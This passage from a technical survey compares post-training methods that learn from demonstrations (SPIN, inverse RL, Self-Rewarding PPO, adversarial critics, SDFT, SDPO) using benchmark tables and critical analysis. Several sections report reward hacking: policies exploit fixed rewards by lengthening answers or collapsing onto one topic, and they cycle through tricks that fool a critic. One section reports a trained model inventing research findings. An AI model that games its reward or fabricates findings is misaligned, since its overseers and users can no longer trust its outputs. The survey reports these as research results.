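SPIN ends below SFT in four of the twelve comparisons: MMLU and HellaSwag on Qwen3-4B, HellaSwag on Mistral-7B, and WinoGrande on Qwen3-14B. SPACE ends below SFT in three. SPIF beats SFT in all twelve, but by less than 1.25 points in eight of them. Its average lead over SFT is 1.79 points on Qwen3-4B, 1.23 on Mistral-7B and 0.73 on Qwen3-14B.

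SPACE and SPIF also score higher than SPIN on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark. With Qwen3-4B, they score 87.24 and 88.55, compared with 86.31 for SPIN. With Mistral-7B, they score 39.52 and 40.44, compared with 39.13 for SPIN.

SPIF's consistency across models makes a real improvement plausible, but the published averages don't show how much the five seeds differed, so a lead of a few tenths of a point means little. Li and colleagues also tested three values of $c$ on Qwen3-4B using the same four benchmarks, and the main results use the best-scoring value, 2. They ran SPIN with its published settings, so some of SPIF's lead on that model may come from better tuning.

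## Deriving a reward from demonstrations and optimising it

SPIN and GSIL need a demonstration for every prompt. Other methods turn the demonstrations into a reward and then optimise it with reinforcement learning, so the model can also train on prompts that have no demonstration.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for a policy that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an expert's behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, stress that developers of language models have to build their reward from human data. With demonstrations as the data, the procedure is a loop:

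1. Sample answers from the current policy.
2. Adjust the reward so that demonstrations score higher than these samples.
3. Train the policy on the new reward, with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, and go back to step 1.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, a different group from the one behind SPIF, write this as a problem with two levels. At the lower level, the policy $\pi_r$ maximises the RLHF objective for a given reward $r$. At the upper level, training chooses $r$ so that $\pi_r$ gives the demonstrations the highest likelihood. The closed form of the lower level gives

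$$\log \pi_r(y|x) = \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

The reference policy does not depend on the reward, and the gradient of $\log Z(x)$ is the average of $\nabla r/\beta$ over answers from $\pi_r$. The gradient of the likelihood with respect to the reward's parameters is therefore

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_E}\left[\nabla r(x,y)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_r}\left[\nabla r(x,y')\right]\Big)$$

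Each step raises the reward of demonstrations and lowers the reward of the policy's own answers. In the earlier two-answer example, the demonstrator gives answer A 60% of the time and the reference policy gives it 50% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, A's reward rises relative to B's until it is $\log 1.5 \approx 0.41$ higher. The policy then also gives A 60% of the time, so the increases and decreases cancel on average.

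SFT would end at the same policy, because the upper level maximises the same likelihood as SFT. Li and colleagues argue that their scheme is less extreme than SFT, using an example with three equally likely answers of which only the third appears in the data. SFT moves all the probability to the third answer, while the two-level scheme gives it 0.79 when the reward is confined between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.5$. But this difference comes from the limit on the reward. Without that limit, the third answer's reward would keep growing and its probability would approach 1.

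### Early tests on language models

The 2024 experiments offer only modest support for the approach. Li and colleagues tested a separate reward model on a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and ran the loop once. A 7-billion-parameter reward model built to reflect human preferences scored the result higher than SFT. However, they had used that same reward model to choose the 10,000 demonstrations, so preference judgements had already shaped the data, as with GSIL.

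They also tested a version that replaces the reward with the policy's log-ratio and includes SPIN as a special case. On the 7-billion-parameter model from the original SPIN experiment, the best of four sampling schedules raised the average over six benchmarks from 59.48 to 61.03, compared with 61.02 after two rounds of SPIN.

*Inverse-RLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) starts from the reverse KL and describes training a discriminator $D$ to recognise demonstrations, then using $\log D - \log(1-D)$ as the reward. As with GSIL's classifier, the ideal score is a log-ratio, here $\log(\pi_E/\pi_\theta)$. But GSIL keeps the old policy in the denominator for a whole round, whereas this discriminator has to be updated every time the policy changes.

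They considered such adversarial training unstable and computationally demanding. They also warned of reward hacking, in which a policy finds answers that score well without being good, and proposed a reward model that needs less compute and is designed to avoid this problem. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) reports that the learned classifier worked well for choosing the best of several sampled answers, but that the earlier study did not train the policy and classifier together or test reasoning.

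### Self-Rewarding PPO

Zhang and colleagues avoid training a reward model. SFT makes some answers more likely than they were under the pretrained model, and Self-Rewarding PPO treats the size of that change as the reward:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{PT}}(y|x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{PT}}$ is the pretrained model. Zhang and colleagues call this the coherent reward, after an earlier method, coherent soft imitation learning. They first run SFT on the demonstrations and keep fixed copies of the pretrained and SFT models. They then train the SFT model further with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard RLHF algorithm. PPO samples answers, estimates how much better or worse each one scored than expected, and adjusts the token probabilities in small steps.

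It may seem odd to train the SFT model on a reward derived from itself. If the penalty measured distance from the pretrained model and its coefficient $\lambda$ were 1, the closed-form optimum would be $\pi_{\mathrm{PT}}\exp(\tilde r) = \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$, and PPO would have nothing to do. But PPO usually penalises distance from the model at which it starts. With the SFT model as the reference, the optimum is

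$$\pi^*(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{PT}}(y|x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and SFT raises the probability of the first from 0.2 to 0.4, so the second falls from 0.8 to 0.6. With $\lambda = 1$, the first answer gets the weight $0.4 \times 2 = 0.8$ and the second gets $0.6 \times 0.75 = 0.45$. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives the first answer a probability of $0.8/1.25 = 0.64$. PPO therefore moves the model further in the same direction as SFT.

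Zhang and colleagues used coefficients of 0.5 and 0.2, for which the same calculation gives 0.83 and 0.99. These coefficients would put the optimum beyond the SFT model, at 0.64 and 0.97, even with the pretrained model as the reference. Actual training stops far short of such values. The learning rate was at most a tenth of the lowest rate they tried for SFT, and PPO made only two or three passes over the prompts.

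### Results against SFT and SPIN

The main experiment used about 326,000 demonstrations from the TULU-v2-mix collection. PPO then used prompts from UltraFeedback without their answers. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, which the model answers either after step-by-step reasoning or directly. AlpacaEval measures how often a language-model judge prefers the model's answer to one from a fixed competitor. Its length-controlled version corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers. The average weights the four benchmarks equally.

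| Benchmark | Pretrained | SFT, two passes | SFT, six passes | SPIN, one round | Self-Rewarding PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, loose | 30.58 | 42.45 | 39.21 | 45.08 | 47.60 |
| IFEval, strict | 29.38 | 40.53 | 35.49 | 38.73 | 41.37 |
| GSM8K | 37.30 | 46.47 | 29.04 | 42.99 | 46.93 |
| GPQA, reasoned | 12.50 | 23.88 | 16.74 | 19.87 | 24.33 |
| GPQA, direct | 27.23 | 26.34 | 29.46 | 26.56 | 26.56 |
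| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.07 | 8.95 | 9.75 | 5.81 | 12.47 |
| AlpacaEval, raw | 0.12 | 4.60 | 4.97 | 4.29 | 13.23 |
| Average | 21.81 | 29.96 | 24.22 | 28.29 | 32.43 |

Self-Rewarding PPO has the highest average score, 2.47 points above SFT. AlpacaEval accounts for about three fifths of that gain and IFEval for most of the rest. The GSM8K improvement of 0.46 points is too small to distinguish from chance. On direct GPQA questions, the method ties with SPIN and scores lower than both the longer SFT run and the pretrained model.

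Results on Llama3-8B are more mixed. The loose IFEval score rose from 28.42 after SFT to 41.49, which is also well above the score for PPO with a reward model trained on preferences. But the reasoned GPQA score fell from 25.67 to 18.30, which contradicts Zhang and colleagues' statement that their method beats SFT on every benchmark.

The baselines leave some doubt about the cause of the gains. Six passes of SFT mostly test the harm of repeating the same data, and the fall in the GSM8K score explains three quarters of the lower average. SPIN was run for a single round, and Zhang and colleagues write that it improved on SFT, although its average is lower than SFT's. Self-Rewarding PPO was also trained on prompts that neither baseline used. The experiments do not include a run restricted to the demonstrations' prompts, which would separate the benefit of the new prompts from that of the reward.

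### Does PPO amplify the errors of SFT?

The coherent reward treats good and bad changes alike. If the answer whose probability SFT raised from 0.2 to 0.4 is wrong, the optimum still raises it to 0.64. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the reward works less well on new prompts when the demonstrations are poor, when SFT overfits, or when the pretrained model is weak. They did not train on deliberately flawed demonstrations, but two of their other experiments are relevant to this problem.

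In one experiment, they gave Mistral-7B further SFT on 9,000 UltraFeedback prompts, few of them about mathematics, with answers from GPT-4. The GSM8K score fell to 35.18, below the pretrained model's 37.30. PPO then raised it to 41.39, whereas it should have fallen again if PPO simply exaggerated everything SFT had done. In the main experiment, the opposite happened to Llama3-8B's reasoned GPQA score. SFT nearly doubled it, from 12.95 to 25.67, and PPO then reversed more than half of the gain.

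The formula describes the probabilities of whole answers, while a benchmark often scores only a final number or letter. Most of an answer's reward can come from its style and format, so PPO may make the model write more like the demonstrator while its accuracy either rises or falls.

In the other experiment, Zhang and colleagues added 40,000 TULU examples to the further SFT stage. The GSM8K score dropped to 27.52, and PPO recovered only three points. PPO improved the weakened model, but the final average of 28.26 was below the 29.96 that plain SFT had reached in the main experiment, so a better SFT stage would have helped more.

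### Does the reward favour long answers?

An answer's reward is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. When the next token is sampled from the SFT model, the expected log-ratio is the KL divergence between the two models' predictions at that point. This is never negative, so each additional token adds to the reward on average.

Zhang and colleagues saw the effect when they gave the reward token by token. Almost every token received a non-negative reward, and the answers kept getting longer while their quality declined. They then gave the whole sum at the token that ends the answer, which stopped the uncontrolled growth in length. They conclude that this change removed the incentive for excessive length.

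That conclusion does not follow from the change they made. If the average reward per token is 0.05, a 100-token answer gets a total of 5 and a 200-token answer gets 10, whether the reward comes gradually or at the end. The total is the same because their version of PPO does not discount later rewards. The change affects how PPO divides the credit among tokens, which evidently made training more stable, but a longer answer can still score higher.

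The AlpacaEval results suggest that some length bias remained. After the additional SFT on 9,000 prompts, PPO raised Mistral-7B's raw win rate from 16.21% to 21.18%, but the length-controlled rate fell from 22.63% to 21.73%. On Llama3-8B, the raw rate rose from 14.29% to 23.48% and the length-controlled rate fell from 19.72% to 19.20%. One would expect this if the answers had mainly become longer. Dividing the reward by the number of tokens is an obvious remedy to test.

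### Can the policy exploit a fixed reward?

The coherent reward is fixed during PPO and has no upper limit. An answer with probability $10^{-30}$ under the pretrained model and $10^{-20}$ under the SFT model has a reward of 23, although its probability is negligible under both. The penalty discourages the policy from moving towards such answers. Zhang and colleagues do not report how the results depend on the penalty's strength, and their short, cautious training gave the policy little opportunity to find weaknesses in the reward. The run in which answers kept getting longer is their clearest example of the policy exploiting the reward.

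Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, show how far a model can exploit another kind of fixed reward. They trained one to write abstracts of research papers. For the reward, they asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial language model, to pick the real abstract from a pair, and told it that the real ones were biomedical. The reward rose steadily, and by the end 125 of 128 sampled abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters.

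In a second run, the judge was a 14-billion-parameter model trained throughout the run to distinguish real abstracts from the policy's latest ones. Nearly all of the policy's abstracts became biomedical, and their diversity fell and then recovered. The comparison between the two runs supports updating the reward as the policy changes, although the judges also differed in other ways.

### Critics that learn alongside the policy

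Since late 2025 several groups have returned to the adversarial training that Sun and van der Schaar considered too unstable, mostly to teach reasoning. Developers usually train reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, by reinforcement learning with a program that checks the final answer. This is impossible for tasks without a checkable answer. SFT is also awkward when the demonstrations contain only answers, because the likelihood of an answer is then a sum over every line of reasoning that could lead to it. An adversarial critic, a model that learns to recognise demonstrations, can score the answer alone, so the policy can learn useful reasoning without being shown any.

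Cai and colleagues derive their method, RARO, from the same likelihood gradient as the two-level scheme. Their first critic classified single answers as coming from the expert or not, but its classifications approached random guessing as the policy improved. RARO therefore gives the critic a demonstration and the policy's answer together, and the critic either picks the expert's answer or labels the pair a tie. The policy receives a full reward if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's, and a partial reward for a tie. The same language model serves as both policy and critic.

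Bou and colleagues use a separate judge, which can be larger than the policy. The judge scores one answer at a time, and the reward is its estimated probability that the answer is a demonstration, so it cannot exceed 1. They cite a proof that maximising such a reward with an ideal judge minimises the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, which is a constant multiple of the chi-squared divergence behind SPIF.

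The table compares learned critics with SFT and with an answer checker. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. DeepMath is a collection of general mathematics problems. All values are percentages.

| Task | SFT | Learned critic | Answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B policy (Cai and colleagues) | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5B policy (Cai and colleagues) | 35.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
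| DeepMath, 7B policy (Cai and colleagues) | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Four-digit multiplication, 4B judge (Bou and colleagues) | 0.5 | 94.9 | 93.8 |
| Countdown in Python, 32B judge (Bou and colleagues) | 44.9 | 87.8 | 85.8 |
| Chemical formulas, 32B judge (Bou and colleagues) | 94.5 | 81.6 | 67.9 |

Much of the gap between SFT and the critics comes from the chance to reason, since the SFT models learned from answers alone. On Countdown, RARO scored 61.3% with 4,096 tokens but 33.1%, below SFT, when limited to 256. SFT still does best where reasoning matters less, as seems to be the case for the chemical formulas. Cai and colleagues also ran three rounds of DPO that always preferred the demonstration to the model's own answer, which is close to SPIN. This scored below SFT on DeepMath at all three model sizes they tried.

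Whether a critic can replace an answer checker depends on the critic's ability. With the 7B policy, RARO scored 8.7 points below the checker on DeepMath. Bou and colleagues matched or exceeded the checker on multiplication and the Python task only by using larger judges and training for longer than they did with the checker. With smaller judges, accuracy was 86.1% on multiplication and 71.8% on the Python task. On the chemical formulas, the learned critic improved accuracy faster than the checker did, possibly because a checker gives no signal when all the sampled answers to a prompt are wrong. A 32-billion-parameter judge may already be able to detect a wrong arithmetic expression, so part of the supervision probably comes from the judge's earlier training rather than the demonstrations.

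In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) train their critic on written-out reasoning. They count the policy's reasoning as a good example if its final answer matches the demonstration's, and as a bad one otherwise. Comparing answers with a known solution is very close to what a verifier does, although they describe their method as working without one.

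Their method beat SFT in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, taking the best of three ways of spacing the reward along the text. The spacing made a large difference on GSM8K, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 85.8% with a reward based on the last token and 38.4% with a reward at every token, compared with 70.1% for SFT. With denser rewards, the learned reward sometimes rose while accuracy did not.

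### What remains unstable

A critic that keeps learning can still be exploited. Without examples of the policy's earlier answers, RARO's critic forgot how to detect tricks the policy had used before, and the policy cycled through a fixed set of them. Removing these examples lowered the 1.5B policy's accuracy on DeepMath from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the level of SFT. Even with the examples, the rewards oscillated when Cai and colleagues trained a model to write poetry. The 7B model's poems still improved, with GPT-5 as judge preferring them to the experts' poems in 25.0% of comparisons, against 5.9% after SFT.

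In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) restrict the reward to a small set of measurable features of an answer, and report improvements over both a base model and an SFT model. People can inspect what such a reward favours, but it ignores any quality that its features leave out.

A perfect critic would still reward only resemblance to the demonstrations. Bou and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health from the title alone. Evaluators who had or were studying for a biomedical doctorate saw a real and a generated abstract side by side, and mistook the real one for the generated one 55% of the time, up from 44% before the model was trained. Bou and colleagues note that the abstracts written after training build their hypotheses on preliminary findings. The model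 must have invented these findings, since it had no research results to draw on.

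## The model as its own teacher: self-distillation from demonstrations

Reward-based methods need an extra model to score answers, either a trained critic or a fixed copy of the SFT model. Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which Shenfeld and colleagues published in January 2026, gets its training signal by putting the demonstration in the model's prompt. Language models can adapt to an example in the prompt without changing their parameters, an ability known as in-context learning. A model usually answers a question better when its prompt contains a good answer to that question, and SDFT trains it to answer that way without the example.

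Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the output probabilities of another, the teacher. In SDFT, the student and teacher are two versions of the same model.

### One training step

The student sees only the prompt $x$. The teacher sees the prompt and a demonstration $c$, followed by an instruction to write its own response and include its thinking. According to Shenfeld and colleagues, this wording is enough to stop the teacher from repeating the demonstration word for word. Each training step then has four parts:

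1. The student writes an answer $y$.
2. At each position in $y$, both versions compute probabilities for the next token. The teacher has the demonstration in its prompt but continues from the student's tokens, including any mistakes.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. The teacher's parameters $\phi$ move a small fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the student's, so $\phi$ becomes $\alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\phi$.

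The objective in the derivation is the reverse KL:

$$L_{\mathrm{SDFT}}(\theta) = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_\phi(\cdot|x,c)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_\phi(y|x,c)}\right]$$

In practice, the forward KL between the two next-token distributions worked better. The student still writes the answers, so training remains on-policy.

Suppose a user asks how much rain fell last week, and the model has to name a function of a weather service. The student gives "forecast" a probability of 0.7, "history" 0.2 and everything else 0.1. The demonstration calls "history", so the teacher gives "forecast" 0.3, "history" 0.6 and everything else 0.1. Under the forward KL, the student's raw score for each token changes in proportion to the teacher's probability minus the student's, which is +0.4 for "history", −0.4 for "forecast" and 0 for the rest.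 SFT on a demonstration with "history" at this point would make larger changes, with +0.8 for "history", −0.7 for "forecast" and −0.1 for the rest.

SDFT and SFT differ more at positions where the demonstration doesn't change the teacher's predictions. There the teacher and student agree, so SDFT barely changes the model, whereas SFT keeps pushing it towards the demonstrator's exact words. This plausibly explains why SDFT causes less forgetting.

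### The implicit reward

Shenfeld and colleagues also derive SDFT as a form of inverse reinforcement learning. They start from the RLHF objective with the current policy $\pi_k$ as the reference and, as in DPO, solve its closed form for the reward, which is $\beta\log(\pi^*_{k+1}/\pi_k)$ plus a constant. The best next policy, $\pi^*_{k+1}$, is unknown, so they assume that the teacher approximates it:

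$$\pi^*_{k+1}(y|x) \approx \pi(y|x,c)$$

They call this the in-context assumption. After dropping $\beta$ and the constant, they obtain the reward

$$r(x,y,c) = \log\frac{\pi(y|x,c)}{\pi_k(y|x)}$$

An answer has a high reward if the demonstration makes it more likely. The reward is a sum of one term per token. In the weather example, the term is $\log(0.6/0.2) = 1.10$ for "history" and $\log(0.3/0.7) = -0.85$ for "forecast". At the current policy, a reinforcement learning step on this reward points in the same direction as a step that reduces the reverse KL.

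The derivation has two gaps. Shenfeld and colleagues drop $\beta$ on the grounds that rescaling a reward does not change the best policy. That is true when reward is the only goal, but not when the objective also penalises distance from $\pi_k$. With this reward and penalty, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_k(y|x)^{1-1/\beta}\,\pi(y|x,c)^{1/\beta}$$

which equals the teacher only if $\beta = 1$. A stronger penalty would put the target somewhere between student and teacher. The other gap is that the equivalence holds for the reverse KL, while the reported models used the forward KL. Both losses lead to the teacher if the student can match it, but a student without the demonstration often cannot.

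### Is a model that has seen the answer a good teacher?

The in-context assumption is that the teacher earns nearly the highest possible reward and is about as close to the current policy as any policy with that reward can be. Shenfeld and colleagues tested both conditions on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with ToolAlpaca, a dataset in which the model must produce the right call from a software tool's description and a user's request. The model solved 42% of the examples on its own and 100% when its prompt included the matching demonstration. The researchers also read 50 of the teacher's answers and found the reasoning valid in every one.

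The perfect score proves little, because the demonstration contains the same call that the scoring program checks for, so a model could score 100% by copying it. The valid reasoning is somewhat better evidence, but both people and models can write a sound justification for an answer they have been shown and could not have found themselves. Giving the teacher a demonstration for a different request and measuring how much its score improved would be more informative.

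A teacher that copies the answer can still be useful, since SFT also trains on the correct answer. SDFT depends on the teacher giving helpful next-token probabilities as the student writes, which the 100% figure does not measure. The student's accuracy on new requests is a better test of the teaching. It reached 70.6%, above the 63.2% for SFT but far below the teacher's score.

To assess closeness, Shenfeld and colleagues measured the KL divergence from the original model, which was 0.68 nats for the teacher and 1.26 nats for a model trained by SFT. The teacher is therefore closer to the original than the SFT model is, but the assumption requires it to be about as close as a fully successful policy can be.

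The paper does not calculate that minimum, but it follows from the original model's success rate. The closest policy that always succeeds is the original model restricted to its correct answers. If the original model succeeds with probability $p$ on a prompt, the divergence is $\log(1/p)$. With $p = 0.42$ on every prompt, this is 0.87 nats, and the average is higher if $p$ varies between prompts with the same mean. The reported 0.68 is below this minimum, so it cannot be the divergence over whole answers at that success rate. It may be an average over tokens, or the success rate and the divergence may have been measured with different prompts or sampling settings. Either way, the second part of the assumption remains largely untested.

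### New skills and old abilities

In the main experiments, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned three skills separately: answering chemistry questions, calling tools and answering clinical questions. The table gives the accuracy on each new task and, under "old", the average over six benchmarks of earlier abilities. "Repair" is a second stage after SFT, in which the model learns from its original version on general prompts. DFT is a variant of SFT that reweights the demonstrations to resemble on-policy data.

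| Method | Chemistry | Old | Tool use | Old | Medicine | Old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.1 | 65.5 | 42.9 | 65.5 | 30.1 | 65.5 |
| SFT | 66.2 | 53.4 | 63.2 | 56.0 | 35.5 | 60.2 |
| SFT with repair | 66.0 | 60.2 | 63.1 | 63.7 | 35.6 | 62.6 |
| DFT | 54.8 | 60.2 | 64.2 | 60.8 | 36.2 | 64.0 |
| SDFT | 70.2 | 64.5 | 70.6 | 65.4 | 40.2 | 65.4 |

SDFT has the best score in every column except the one for the untrained model's old abilities, where it comes within a point of the best. Some individual scores changed more than the averages did. After chemistry training with SDFT, the score on IFEval, the instruction-following test, fell from 74.3 to 66.8, compared with 35.3 after SFT. The HumanEval programming score rose from 65.8 to 68.9. SDFT sharply reduced forgetting but did not eliminate it, as Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge.

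In a harder test, they trained one model on the three skills in turn. The model kept each skill while it learned the next with SDFT, but with SFT each skill deteriorated soon after training moved to the next one.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the gains on new tasks to fewer compounding errors, but the first section showed that this explanation isn't guaranteed to hold in general. Their tool-use experiments give direct evidence that sampling from the student matters. They also trained students on the teacher's answers, once by imitating the text and once by matching the teacher's probabilities on a fixed set of answers. Both methods did better than ordinary SFT but worse than SDFT, which used the same kind of teacher.

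They also measured how often at least one of up to 128 sampled answers was correct. SDFT stayed ahead of both SFT and the original model, so it had done more than raise the probability of answers that were already likely.

These tests used good demonstrations. For chemistry, GPT-4o attempted each question up to eight times, and Shenfeld and colleagues kept one attempt with the correct final answer. They leave flawed demonstrations to future work.

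The method also depends on how well a model can learn from its prompt. On the chemistry task, SDFT scored below SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, about four points above it with 7 billion parameters, and seven points above it with 14 billion. Shenfeld and colleagues expect the advantage to keep growing with model size. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from three models in one family, tested on one task.

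### Learning new facts

To test whether the model could learn new facts, Shenfeld and colleagues used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after the model's training data ended. GPT-5 wrote questions and answers about the articles. The "indirect" questions depend on the new facts without asking for them, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year. Under strict accuracy, an answer is correct only if every detail is right.

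| Method | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Continued pre-training on the articles | 9 | 37 | 7 |
| SFT on questions and answers | 80 | 95 | 80 |
| SDFT | 89 | 100 | 98 |
| Original model with the right article in its prompt | 91 | 100 | 100 |

SDFT performs almost as well as a model that can read the article while answering. The SFT model scored 80 on both direct and indirect questions, so its knowledge transferred to the indirect ones. This counts against Shenfeld and colleagues' conclusion that SFT teaches specific answers without reliably adding the facts to the model's wider knowledge.

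The comparison also gave SDFT more information, because its teacher had both the answer and the full article in its prompt, while SFT trained only on questions and answers. Strict accuracy fell to 75 when the teacher had only the article and was lower still when it had only the answer, so SDFT did worse than SFT when both had the same information. SDFT's advantage on new facts seems to come from a teacher that can combine the article with the answer, and a developer with only demonstrations should not expect it.

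### Reasoning models, and what else the student picks up

Many datasets contain final answers without the reasoning behind them. SFT on such data can teach a reasoning model to stop reasoning, because it trains the model to imitate short answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by training Olmo-3-7B-Think on the medical dataset. SFT lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and its average output from 4,612 tokens to 3,273. SDFT raised accuracy to 43.7%, with an average output of 4,180 tokens. The teacher writes in the model's usual style, so its probabilities still favor a full line of reasoning when the demonstration has none.

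The same closeness makes large changes of style difficult. Shenfeld and colleagues found it hard to use SDFT to turn a model that answers directly into one that reasons step by step.

The student can also learn habits that make sense only for the teacher. A teacher with an article in its prompt may begin its answer with "Based on the text", and the student sometimes wrote such phrases even when it had no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly solved this. Shenfeld and colleagues call this a heuristic fix, and it would not keep the student from learning subtler signs of the teacher's extra information later in an answer.

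### A related method that forgets

The strongest evidence against a general claim for self-distillation comes from *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind SPACE), which studied self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO). SDPO's teacher is also a copy of the student with extra information in its prompt, but that information is feedback or a correct solution instead of an outside demonstration. In these experiments, it was a solution that had previously proved correct.

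They compared SDPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and rewards each one relative to the group's average. GRPO gives each answer a single reward, while SDPO gives a target for every token it trains on.

The main model was Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, which learned mathematics, science, tool use and coding in that order. The SDPO teacher in this table stayed frozen. AIME is an American mathematics competition. The average covers ten benchmarks.

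| After training on | AIME, GRPO | AIME, SDPO | Tool use, GRPO | Tool use, SDPO | Average, GRPO | Average, SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.71 | 32.71 | 48.90 | 48.90 | 61.60 | 61.60 |
| Mathematics | 44.67 | 56.42 | 50.48 | 52.06 | 64.47 | 64.26 |
| Science | 54.88 | 49.29 | 52.06 | 48.49 | 66.89 | 66.97 |
| Tool use | 56.21 | 41.13 | 58.71 | 37.35 | 69.12 | 59.00 |
| Coding | 57.29 | 34.38 | 57.72 | 9.93 | 69.90 | 52.55 |

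SDPO learned mathematics faster, and after all four stages it still had the better science score, 70.71 against 61.85. But it lost nearly all its gain on AIME, and its tool-use score ended far below where it began.

Forgetting does not explain the whole decline. The tool-use score fell from 48.49 to 37.35 during the stage meant to teach tool use. When Wang and colleagues trained the original model on tool use alone, SDPO raised the score to 55.51, so the earlier stages must have made tool use harder to learn. One possible reason is that a model damaged by earlier training is also a worse teacher.

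The results differed between models. Olmo-3-7B-Think started with an average of 46.03 and ended the same four stages at 45.62. It forgot little overall but also gained little, while GRPO reached 59.88.

### How fast should the teacher change?

The teacher's update rate had a large effect. At 5% per step, about 8% of the teacher's starting parameters remain in the average after 50 steps, compared with about 61% at 1%. In the tool-use stage of the four-stage test, SDPO with a 5% rate collapsed, and almost every score fell to zero. The model endlessly repeated the formatting command that puts a final answer in a box, which the mathematics and science prompts had required but the tool-use prompts did not.

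Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse to a feedback loop. Because the teacher is a recent copy of the student, it gives a high probability to the common tokens the student writes, and the next update makes those tokens even more likely. Moving coding ahead of tool use avoided the total collapse, but tool use still scored 0.74%.

Shenfeld and colleagues had seen part of this problem. Training diverged when they used the current student as the teacher, and a frozen teacher was stable but gave worse results, so they updated the teacher slowly, trying rates of 1%, 2% and 5%. In Wang and colleagues' single-domain tests, a frozen teacher worked best for tool use, a 1% rate for mathematics and a 2% rate for science.

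Wang and colleagues undid most of the harm of the 5% rate by changing the schedule. They replaced the continuous 5% updates with one larger update every ten steps and froze the teacher in between. Over ten steps, the teacher took in about as much of the student as before. After mathematics training, the AIME score was 55.00, compared with 34.38 for continuous updates and 56.42 for a frozen teacher. This suggests that the harm came more from the target constantly moving than from how recent the teacher was.

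### Do the SDPO results apply to SDFT?

Wang and colleagues did not test SDFT. Their teacher saw a previously correct solution, and their loss was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a compromise between forward and reverse KL. Their main model generated up to 14,336 tokens per answer, compared with 2,048 in the SDFT skill experiments. A model trained with SDFT also learned three skills in sequence without a comparable decline, using update rates within the range Wang and colleagues tested.

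The comparison with GRPO is not entirely fair either, because SDPO's learning rate was ten times GRPO's. A larger learning rate usually makes a model learn faster and forget more, which is the pattern in the table. The result is still relevant to SDFT, because SDPO's rate of $10^{-5}$ was one of the three that Shenfeld and colleagues tried.

One of Wang and colleagues' comparisons even supports part of the case for SDFT. They ran SFT as well as GRPO and SDPO on another model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, through mathematics, science and tool use. The average score started at 51.61 and ended at 71.84 with GRPO, 11.63 with SDPO and 0.00 with SFT. Self-distillation did badly, but better than SFT, which is the method Shenfeld and colleagues compared it with.

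The theoretical argument in *Denser ≠ Better* applies more directly to SDFT because it concerns any teacher with extra information. Suppose the original model gives two correct answers with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1 and is wrong the rest of the time. The closest policy that is always right keeps the same proportions, with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, and is 0.92 nats from the original. Suppose a demonstration resembles the second answer, and the teacher gives the two answers with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. This teacher is also always right, but it is 1.87 nats from the original. A student that matched it would move about twice as far as the closest policy without being more accurate.

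Wang and colleagues prove that this excess is never negative, and that it is zero only when the teacher's probabilities match those of the closest policy. So the second part of the in-context assumption will usually fail to some degree. Their inference from this to forgetting is less secure, because they assume that greater divergence causes more forgetting. The theorem also compares the teacher with an ideal policy that GRPO may not reach.

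These results undermine the broader claim that training a model on its own samples is enough to prevent forgetting, since SDPO does this and its models still forgot badly. SDFT may avoid the problem through better demonstrations, shorter answers or gentler settings. Running SDFT and GRPO on the same sequence of tasks would help show which.

When forgetting does occur, part of it is easy to undo. Wang and colleagues averaged the parameters of the mathematics-trained SDPO model with those of the original model. This raised the GPQA science score from 58.72 to 62.25, near the original 62.94, while the AIME mathematics score fell only from 56.42 to 51.67.

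### Long reasoning

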